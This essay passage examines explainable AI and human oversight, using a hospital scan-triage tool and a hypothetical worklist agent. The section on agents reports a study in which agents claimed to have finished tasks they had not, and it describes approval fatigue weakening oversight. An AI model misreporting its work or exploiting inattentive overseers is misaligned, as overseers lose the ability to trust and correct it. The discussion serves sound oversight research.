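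An explanation can correctly predict a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model works. Rudin imagines a program that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, but not race. Race correlates with both, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A judge who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly believe that the program uses race. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* calls this kind of account a "how-possibly" explanation because it describes one way the opaque model might work.

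Researchers can test for faithfulness by changing the inputs that the explanation mentions. If removing the portable-scanner label lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.30, the label did affect the score. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* instead builds a new predictor from the explanation alone and measures how far it falls short of the original model. The gap was small on the datasets it used, which suggests that an opaque model with such explanations reveals almost as much as a readable model would. But the imaginary rule about race would also do well on this test, so matching predictions is weaker evidence of faithfulness than changing the inputs.

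How much faithfulness matters to an operator depends on how they use the explanation. A doctor who reads that a patient takes blood thinners can check whether that is true, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters more when the doctor wants to predict what the model will do with the next patient, because a made-up reason doesn't help with that prediction.

Even a faithful explanation can leave people with false beliefs, because they fill in what it leaves out. In the *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) experiments, participants understood what an explanation stated well but struggled to recognise what it left open. The formats they understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. Someone who learns that the shadow contributed 0.35 may assume that the tool recognised it as blood.

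*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a sleep-diagnostics study, reports that users' average confidence was 9.1 with a transparent assistant and 7.8 with an opaque one. One participant said they could rely on the AI "having marked everything important". That confidence may have gone beyond what the explanations supported, because an explanation of the marks on a recording does not reveal what the system failed to mark.

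### A readable model can still mislead its user

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested whether people who can see inside a simple model are better at catching its mistakes. They should be if understanding a model's workings is enough. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and people saw either the numbers inside it, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, or only its predictions. These combinations made four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

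People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-fact version, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

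A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, and tested this on another 800 people. Without a warning, people again corrected the model less when they saw the formula. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, estimates improved and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

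The participants were lay people using one kind of formula, so trained operators might do better. Still, the result complicates de Regt's criterion, under which a person understands a system if they can foresee what it will do. The participants who could best foresee the formula's predictions were no better at noticing a wrong one. An operator needs to both foresee the output and compare it with the case in front of them.

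Later studies also found that making a model readable has less effect than one might expect. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who saw how a forecasting model worked adjusted its forecasts less, but the group given no explanation reported the highest understanding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals. Being allowed to adjust a readable model's predictions significantly affected whether people chose to use it, but seeing its curves did not.

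People can learn to read such curves. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people with varying expertise correctly answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions about a readable model. Finding a model's faults is harder. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues trained a readable model on too little data so that it would make systematic errors, such as predicting more cyclists in high winds. After 16 practice cases with feedback, 42 people's predictions were off by an average of 99 bike rentals, compared with 121 for the model. But when asked where the model was most wrong, they chose the right range only 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. No group used an opaque model, so the curves may have contributed less to the participants' success than practice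 or ordinary knowledge of when people cycle.

### An opaque tool can be predictable

Conversely, an operator can use a tool well even if nobody can follow its workings, provided the operator has compared enough of its flags with confirmed diagnoses to know its typical errors. Zhou and Danks add that test queries can reveal how changes in the input alter the output, even for a deep network. For example, a supplier can submit the same scan with and without a calcium deposit and record the two scores.

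Afroogh and colleagues would stop trying to explain opaque models to users. They want qualified experts to test and certify systems instead, and would keep the study of a model's internals as technical work for specialists.

Testing suits the operator in many ways, but it only covers the conditions the testers thought to include. Suppose the hospital buys more portable scanners and starts using them for patients who are not very ill. A harmless shadow that used to score 0.30 will now score 0.70 because of the portable-scanner label. The tool has not changed, but the reader's past experience with it is now misleading. If all the test scans came from hospitals that kept portable scanners for their sickest patients, the test results would have given no warning. The Shapley values would have, because they showed that the score depended heavily on something other than the image.

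Technical interpretability can be valuable to operators even if they never see its results in technical form, because it helps specialists find weaknesses that ordinary testing and experience would miss.

### How specialists' findings reach operators

In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their formula put a high price on each extra bathroom, so they could foresee that it would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Seeing the same number didn't help participants correct the price, but a plain warning that the apartment was unusual did. The specialists needed to see inside the model to find the problem, while the users needed to know which cases it affected.

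The Shapley values suggest that the scan tool may be using the scanner label as a shortcut, but they come from only one case. To check, the supplier could collect scans with confirmed diagnoses from both types of scanner, run each with and without the label, and count how many false flags the label causes. If it causes many, the supplier could retrain the network or remove the label from the files. Until then, it could give readers the rate of false flags on portable scans and show a warning whenever such a scan comes up. It could also add to the operating limits that readers already know by stating that nobody has tested the tool on portable scans of patients who are not seriously ill.

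Warnings of this kind only work if the software can detect the cases that need them. A portable scan is easy to detect because its file is labelled. For less obvious oddities, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual inputs and alert the user. That model would also make mistakes, and a reader might assume that a case without an alert was normal.

Findings can also fail to reach operators, as the Army's test results on the Patriot did. A supplier might record the scanner problem in a technical report that no reader opens, or warn the hospital's managers and assume they will pass it on. Someone has to be responsible for turning the finding into an instruction that a reader can follow during a night shift.

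That duty continues after the supplier fixes the problem. A reader who has learned to discount flags on portable scans needs to know that the tool has changed, or they will keep dismissing flags that are now more likely to be real bleeds.

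## What must a trained operator know and be able to do?

Someone who reads scans with the hospital's AI tool needs to know several things before the first shift:

- What the tool is for. It decides which scans a reader should open first, and its makers did not intend it to rule out a bleed.
- Its operating limits. The makers tested it only on adults, and never on portable scans of patients who were not seriously ill.
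- How often it is wrong on each type of case, with separate figures for false flags and missed bleeds.
- How it typically fails, for example by flagging calcium deposits and missing thin bleeds along the skull.

During the shift, the operator also needs signs that a particular output may be wrong, a way to check it, and the time, means and authority to reject it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, which the discussion guide *Understanding for AI in UK Defence* reproduces, similarly says that staff may need to know a system's purpose, the right environment for it, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it can fail. How much they need to know depends on their role.

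Operators need this knowledge even when the tool is accurate. Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer, to find out what medical experts want to know when they are first introduced to a diagnostic assistant. The researchers hold that accurate predictions alone are not enough for people and AI to work well together.

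The figures should come from the operator's own workplace where possible. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reporting which patients and which stage of care a clinical tool is for, and how it performs at the hospital that will use it. It also recommends tracing where the key inputs come from and how they relate to clinicians' judgement. For example, a doctor orders a portable scan because a patient looks too ill to move, and the scan tool then raises the score partly because the scan is portable. A reader who treats the high score and the doctor's worry as independent signs of a bleed counts the same worry twice.

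### What it is worth to know the operating limits

Suppose the hospital compares the tool's output with confirmed diagnoses for 200 scans. Readers working without the tool are right on 80% of scans from each type of scanner.

| | Standard scanners | Portable scanners | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Reader alone is right | 144 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Tool is right | 171 (95%) | 12 (60%) | 183 (91.5%) |
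| Reader follows the tool only on standard scans | 171 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 187 (93.5%) |

A reader who always follows the tool is right 91.5% of the time. A reader who follows it on standard scans but uses their own judgement on portable ones is right 93.5% of the time, or four more correct readings in every 200. The gain equals the share of portable scans multiplied by the difference in accuracy on them between the reader and the tool (0.10 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.02). To get it, the reader only has to know that the tool is less accurate than they are on portable scans, not how the network works internally.

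The same knowledge is more useful if the hospital buys more portable scanners. If half of the 200 scans were portable, a reader who always followed the tool would be right 77.5% of the time, less often than one who ignored it. The selective reader would still be right 87.5% of the time. No one could have predicted this from the tool's original average of 91.5%.

The best rule also depends on the reader. A trainee who is right on only half of the portable scans would do better to follow the tool even there, and probably better still to call a senior colleague. The hospital should be cautious about a rule based on 20 scans. The tool got 12 of them right, so its true accuracy on portable scans could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. These percentages also count a missed bleed, which can kill, as no worse than a false flag.

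Sorting scans by scanner type catches only some of the tool's errors. If the tool's mistakes and the reader's were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 3 of the 200 scans, and a reader who could always tell which of the two was right would reach about 98%. The real maximum is probably lower, because some scans are hard for everyone, but it still leaves room to improve on 93.5%. To do so, the reader needs information about the individual scan.

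### Signs that a particular output may be wrong

Researchers who study pilots and other operators use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Endsley later found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

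*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted Endsley's levels to autonomous systems such as unmanned vehicles. The original levels describe what the operator knows about the situation, while the adapted ones describe what the system should show the operator about itself.

| Level | What the operator does (Endsley) | What the system shows (Chen and colleagues) | Example with the scan tool |
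|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives the elements of the situation | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | The tool has flagged this scan and wants to move it to the top |
| 2 | Comprehends what they mean together | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The portable-scanner label raised the score |
| 3 | Projects what will happen next | Predicted results, their likelihood and the uncertainty | Four in ten outputs on portable scans are wrong |

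Endsley's levels build on each other, since a reader who has not noticed a bright patch cannot work out what it means. A system can skip a level of transparency, however. Chen and colleagues say that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasoning. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also matches the levels to the task. In a familiar task, people can often tell what a robot will do from its visible actions, but they benefit from more information while it is planning or when much is uncertain.

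Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If a system is unreliable, an operator who learns more about it should trust it less. One of their examples is an unmanned vehicle that tends to be unreliable on a certain kind of terrain. Its operator needs to know this for the same reason that the reader needs to know about portable scanners.

The National Academies summarise an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that compared the levels. When the display added the system's reasoning to the basic information, operators' correct use of its advice rose by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty as well raised correct use by only 2%, but correct rejection by 14%. Such information may therefore be especially useful for catching mistakes. However, the National Academies found that transparency studies varied widely in what they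 showed people, so this one comparison does not settle what every display should include.

The signs that an automated system may be wrong can be very simple. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which people searched an overhead image for a target. They could get an instant hint from an automated assistant that was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for a human commander who was always right. Before choosing, some saw possible signs of error: the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that had supplied the data, or both.

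Such signs can also mislead. Lebiere and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove them, or make the tool less accurate while the screen still indicated that nothing was wrong. Signs could also mislead without an attacker. If software updates the "last checked" date on a target record whenever someone opens the file, the date will suggest a recent check even though nobody has checked the building.

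Researchers disagree about how much an operator should learn on the job. Some say that operators' knowledge of systems that keep learning will go out of date, so the screen has to keep them informed. Others reply that people in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate a system while using it, and must learn about it beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The answer depends partly on whether the software can recognise the problem. A tool that cannot distinguish calcium from blood cannot warn the person reading the scan about a particular deposit, so that person has to know about the weakness in advance.

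### The power to refuse

An operator who knows that an output is wrong may still be unable to do anything about it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces risk, and argues that the overseer must meet four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not provide it, and neither does an objection form that nobody reads. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. This knowledge can have gaps, provided the person knows enough to reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. People can lose it through exhaustion, or because a job is so dull that no normal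 person could keep paying attention. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

Intelligibility mainly gives operators epistemic access. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but lacked this knowledge. By contrast, hospital staff who read scans might know every weakness of the scan tool but have no button for moving a falsely flagged scan back down the list. Or the hospital might pay them by the scan, so that each careful check costs them money.

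Time affects several of these conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that someone with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not learn enough to judge it, and someone with only a split second to override may not manage to press the button. A hospital that expects readers to check doubtful flags therefore has to allow time for those checks when it sets the number of scans per reader.

Operators also need to be safe from punishment when they reject an output for good reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says it is a mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in its summary *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), adds that operators should be able to act "without fear of repercussions".

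Having to justify a refusal in writing can also discourage people from refusing, especially, as Sterz and colleagues suggest, when they think they cannot explain their objection well. A hospital that wants a record could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the reader agreed with the tool.

Intentions are harder for an employer to control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues warn against giving one person conflicting jobs. For example, a manager who has to hire the best candidates may be a poor choice to check hiring software for unfairness if the only way to correct it is to interview people who look less suitable.

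Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. But they don't say how much knowledge or power a given job requires, so an employer needs some way to find out.

### Testing whether operators understand a system

Asking operators whether they understand the system is an unreliable test because people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes a review of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's perceived and actual awareness of a situation. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% said that they had become more complacent. Overestimating awareness is dangerous because people who don't realize they have lost track of a situation tend to carry on instead of slowing down and looking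 for more information.

It is better to test what operators can do. The hospital could set its readers three tasks:

1. Predict what the tool will do with new scans while it is switched off.
2. Use the tool on scans with confirmed diagnoses, accepting its correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones.
3. Look at descriptions of patients and say for which of them nobody should rely on the tool.

On the 200 scans above, a reader who assumed the tool was always right would be correct 91.5% of the time without understanding anything about it. The first two tasks should therefore include many portable scans and scans showing calcium deposits or thin bleeds. The third task should include a child, but also some ordinary patients, so that nobody can pass by refusing to use the tool on anyone.

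Readers have to do both parts of the second task well, rejecting wrong outputs and accepting correct ones. Chen and colleagues call accepting a wrong output misuse and rejecting a correct one disuse. Suppose a test contains ten wrong outputs and ten correct ones. A reader who rejects all 20 catches every error but also rejects all the correct advice. A reader who rejects eight of the wrong outputs and one of the correct ones understands the tool much better, despite missing two errors.

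The first two tasks are separate because someone can succeed at one and fail at the other. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who could best predict the formula's output were no better at noticing when it was wrong. The pass mark should depend on how the reader uses the tool. A reader who only sorts the worklist can be allowed to miss more of the tool's errors than one who has to rule out a bleed. Readers should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the tool.

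Like the supplier's own tests, this kind of test covers only the failures that someone thought to include. It also takes place in a quiet room, and a reader who does well there may do much worse at four in the morning with 30 scans waiting. The hospital should therefore also check performance during normal work.

### When the system is an agent

The scan tool produces one output per scan and leaves the decision to the reader. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Suppose the hospital installs an agent that reorders the worklist, requests follow-up scans, messages the wards and drafts reports. If the agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reader spends ten seconds checking each one, the reader needs 100 minutes to check one hour's work.

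Operators also need to understand how errors accumulate over a task. If each action is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, a task of 100 actions has only about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. Operators therefore need to know how often whole tasks go wrong, as well as which actions can't be undone and what the agent has permission to change.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that asking a person to approve each step does not solve this problem. People who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. They rely on the agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct.

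Mitchell and colleagues also think that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires, because people get less practice doing the work. They see a further risk if developers use approvals to train the agent. A tired person approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training could reward the agent for producing more output like that.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and the person has to keep up. This is a good answer on workload, but their evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct, since it relies partly on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

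Many of their remedies reduce how many decisions a person has to make. The agent can handle routine actions alone, present related actions as one batch for review, and stop for explicit approval before anything consequential. Other remedies keep the person alert and skilled, for example by having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or regularly do the work without the agent. The employer can also plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether the person catches them. This would also help with the quiet-room problem, although a hospital would have to ensure that no planted error affected a patient's treatment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that some of this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

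Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, would have the person in charge do much of the work before the agent starts. That person writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand over to a human. For the hospital's agent, the purpose might be to get urgent scans read sooner, and one limit might be that it may never cancel a scan. It might have to consider how long patients with less urgent scans have already waited, and hand over to a reader whenever a child's scan arrives. After the agent has worked for a while, the person reviews what it did and revises the instructions.

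Inspection can reveal problems that nobody would see in a single action. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's messages. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students and would never have approved that pattern. An operator therefore has to understand how an agent's many small choices add up, as well as what it might do next.

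The record of the agent's work must be short and clear enough for a person to read. Baum and colleagues say that a million justifications would not be enough if no human could get through them. The agent's own account may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents in which some reported finishing tasks that were still incomplete, so the hospital should check the agent's report against the worklist.

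Inspection comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. The National Academies likewise do not expect people supervising very fast systems to step in before an error happens, though these supervisors may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone. It could let the agent move a scan up the list, since a reader can move it back, but require a doctor's approval before the agent releases a report that could lead to treatment.

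Baum and colleagues admit that written instructions and regular inspections could create an illusion of control if people treat them as paperwork. They also say that organisations should delay using a high-risk agent if it needs this kind of oversight and current technology cannot support it.

Their view differs from the earlier argument that people are responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. They hold that whoever sets an agent's instructions must answer for harm within that person's role, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm, because that person had a chance to take precautions against harm of that kind. But owing an explanation is different from deserving blame, and someone who took reasonable precautions may have a good excuse. The two views are therefore compatible if the earlier argument is about blame.

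Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. A hospital would probably divide the job between a manager, who writes the instructions, and a reader on the night shift, who deals with whatever the agent hands over. That reader would need to know what the agent has already done, which of its actions they can still reverse, and whether they have the authority to switch it off.

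## Is proven reliability enough without an explanation?

Hospital staff who know where the scan tool tends to fail may still not know why it flagged a particular scan. If tests show that the tool is right more often than they are, it isn't obvious that they need to know. Some writers think good evidence of reliability is enough, and that requiring explanations as well would lead to more deaths. Others think nobody should act on a serious output without knowing the reason for it. Both groups want operators to know what a system was tested for, so they mainly disagree about explanations of individual outputs.

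### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard of explanation critics want to set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. By 2019 they had also prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it worked. Evidence that patients got better justified both prescriptions.

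Treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make the disease less likely to return, and only a series of trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and wants hospitals to choose tools by tested results.

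The usual counterexample is a neural network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as safer than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who urgently needed treatment. The researchers noticed the danger because a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

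London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for anything else. London's remedy is to test a system for the exact decision it will support, compare it with current practice in trials that follow patients, and discourage any other use. But a hospital has to suspect a problem before it can design a test to reveal it, and in this case the suspicion came from a readable model. The comparison with drugs also makes many AI tools seem better tested than they are, because they reach hospitals after tests on stored scans instead of trials on patients. And unlike an aspirin tablet, which is the same everywhere, an AI tool receives input that changes with the scanner and the patients.

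### Justified belief in an opaque system

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good record justifies belief. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. One of their examples is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor does not have to retrace the calculation, but someone must have shown that the system is reliable, using four kinds of evidence:

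- Verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some artificial simplification in the model.
- The record of successes and failures in building and running such systems.
- The judgement of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could do this. An explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second program, which a doctor has no more reason to believe than the first, and explaining the second program would take a third. This is a good reason not to accept an explanation such as a heat map without checking it. But it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, such as a set of three if-then rules, and researchers can test a second program by changing the inputs it names and seeing whether the original model's output changes.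 Durán and Jongsma also waver, saying that their theory does not require transparency but later calling transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

Even a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby will probably develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing the output but not acting on it without further thought. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between believing and acting. An explanation could help, since a doctor who knew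 which signs had produced the warning could watch them while waiting.

### Handlers and their dogs

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If a person can intervene, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one takes too much time to read in combat. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a "check box" and put poorly trained people in charge of any system that has it. UK defence policy likewise gives more weight to tested performance than to explanation.

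Wood proposes that soldiers learn a system the way a handler learns a combat dog. The handler can't inspect the dog's mind, but after long training together knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do and still predict this dog less well. Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog called Buddy. A stranger told to watch for faster and more frantic sniffing wouldn't know what to compare it with.

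Wood's military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames failures of teamwork between the crew, their combat system and other units. Wood thinks better communication would have prevented the disaster, and nobody on board needed an explanation of how the system processed information for that.

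The example of Buddy supports Wood's argument less well than Wood intends. Wood needs to know why the dog is sniffing, because it may be about to eat something poisonous or may only be looking for a place to relieve itself. A handler who knows the dog can tell which from its behaviour. The scan tool may draw the same outline and show the same score for blood and for calcium, so its operator has no similar cue, and an explanation is one way to provide one.

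Handlers also see a dog's mistakes as they happen, while someone who reads scans may hear about a missed bleed weeks later, or never. Software can change overnight after an update, which dogs don't do. Familiarity is therefore most useful with stable systems whose errors show quickly.

### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the machine that makes it. A child owes her parents a reason for hitting her brother, but not for suddenly starting to dance. Similarly, Robbins sees no need for an explanation from a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins says the program cannot cause harm, because any arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it, but concedes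 in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program detects one.

For decisions that do call for a reason, Robbins presents a dilemma:

1. An explanation helps only if someone can judge whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
2. To judge this, they must already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision.
3. If they know that, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program whose reasoning is open to view.
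4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary wherever its explanations would be useful.

Suppose a lender's system rejects one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and accepts another for having little debt relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. The reasons for the rejection are terrible, while the reasons for the acceptance look sound. Robbins thinks a lender who can tell the difference could simply program the sound reasons into the system.

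The third step doesn't follow, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A radiologist knows that the type of scanner is not evidence of blood, but could not write rules that pick out fresh blood from the pixels of a scan. Robbins similarly observes that doctors judge moles by eye and find it hard to say what a malignant one looks like. They would still reject a diagnosis based on the patient's surname. Even a complete list of good reasons would not be enough to write a program, because the lender would still have to decide how much weight to give to debt, savings, income and rent. Machine learning is a way of finding those weights from data.

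Some reasons are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on the exact colour of a patient's eyes. Researchers could investigate the link and, if it proved real, add it to an ordinary program. Robbins concludes that such an explanation may advance medicine but cannot justify today's diagnosis. That seems right, but a doctor who sees such a strange reason can still order another test before starting treatment.

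Explanations are therefore better at exposing a bad output than at confirming a good one. A reader who learns that the scanner label raised the score has reason to look again, but one who learns that a bright patch raised it learns little. The dilemma still fully applies where nobody can judge the reasons, as with a program that explains each brushstroke of a modern painting, or where a few known factors with known weights determine the answer.

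Robbins also rejects the view that reliability is enough. For example, a nurse who asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient will not be satisfied to hear that the surgeon is the best in the world. If a decision needs a reason, Robbins would not let opaque machine learning make it, however accurate the system.

### What a good record leaves out

A surgeon's record is some evidence of how today's operation will go. Similarly, if an operator knows nothing else about a case, the system's average accuracy is the best available guess at how likely its output is to be right. But once the operator knows that a scan came from a portable scanner, the overall average is the wrong figure, as the earlier calculation with 200 scans showed. No hospital can publish a separate figure for every kind of patient, and a patient may be unusual in a way that nobody recorded. An explanation can sometimes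 reveal that a case is unusual by showing that the output depends on something odd.

Proving reliability also takes many cases. Let *p* be the share of bleeds that the scan tool misses. The chance that it catches all *n* bleeds in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect result on 300 bleeds is good evidence that the tool misses no more than about 1 in 100. If only a tenth of bleeds appear on portable scans, the supplier needs about 3,000 bleeds in total to support the same claim for portable scanners.

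A group of large hospitals could collect that many cases, but an army usually can't. US Patriot units fired at nine missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, and even if all nine attempts had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been more than one in four. Simulated attacks can add cases, but only of the kinds that somebody thought to simulate.

Conditions also change after the test. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A hospital can detect such differences by tracking results, but some patients may be harmed before it does.

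A system can also be right for a bad reason. Robbins describes a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking balanced. It may be the best move, but nobody should rely on that player's advice about the next one. Likewise, if the scan tool flags a real bleed because of the scanner label, the result still counts as a success in an ordinary test.

Testers can uncover some bad reasons for a system's decisions without examining its inner workings. In a chapter of *Beyond Algorithms* (Strahovnik and Miklavčič, 2025), Martin Justin cites ProPublica journalists' analysis of past predictions by COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest. The journalists found that it gave different risk levels to comparable defendants of different skin colours. Justin concludes that a decision process can become more transparent while the system inside it stays opaque. However, the analysis did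 not reveal the cause of the difference, which a court needs to know to correct it.

Engineers could look for such causes before anyone uses the system, so the danger of bad reasons is an argument for technical interpretability at least as much as for an explanation on the operator's screen.

### Readable models and approximate explanations

Rudin would avoid the choice between an opaque model and a doubtful explanation by using a model that people can read. Rudin argues that explaining opaque models is likely to "perpetuate bad practices". An explanation from a second model must also be wrong in places, because a second model that matched the original perfectly could replace it. For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin would therefore forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. London could accept that rule, since it sacrifices no accuracy. They disagree when the readable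 model performs worse, which is more likely with images than with a short list of facts about a person.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that favouring interpretable systems over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". Doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and a tool does no good if doctors ignore it. Suppose doctors read 80% of scans correctly without help, and are equally likely to follow a tool whether it is right or wrong. If they follow an opaque tool with 95% accuracy half the time, they are right on 87.5% of scans (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80). If they follow an interpretable tool with 92% accuracy nine times in ten, they are right on 90.8% (0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80).

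The argument depends on the assumption that people follow a tool more closely when it is readable. In the apartment-price experiments, people followed a readable formula no more closely than an opaque one. A hospital could also encourage staff to use the opaque tool by, for example, showing them its results on their own patients.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's distrust of explanations for opaque models but come closer to London's conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about a model's decision for an individual patient. When a heat map highlights the right part of a chest X-ray, doctors tend to assume the model found what they would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues consider explanations more useful for checking a model's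 general behaviour, and recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals, as a more direct route to safety.

They were writing about the methods of 2021. Language models can now generate fluent written explanations, which are easier to check against a patient's record than a heat map is. But the experiments with planted hints showed that these explanations can leave out what influenced the answer, so the doubt about individual cases remains.

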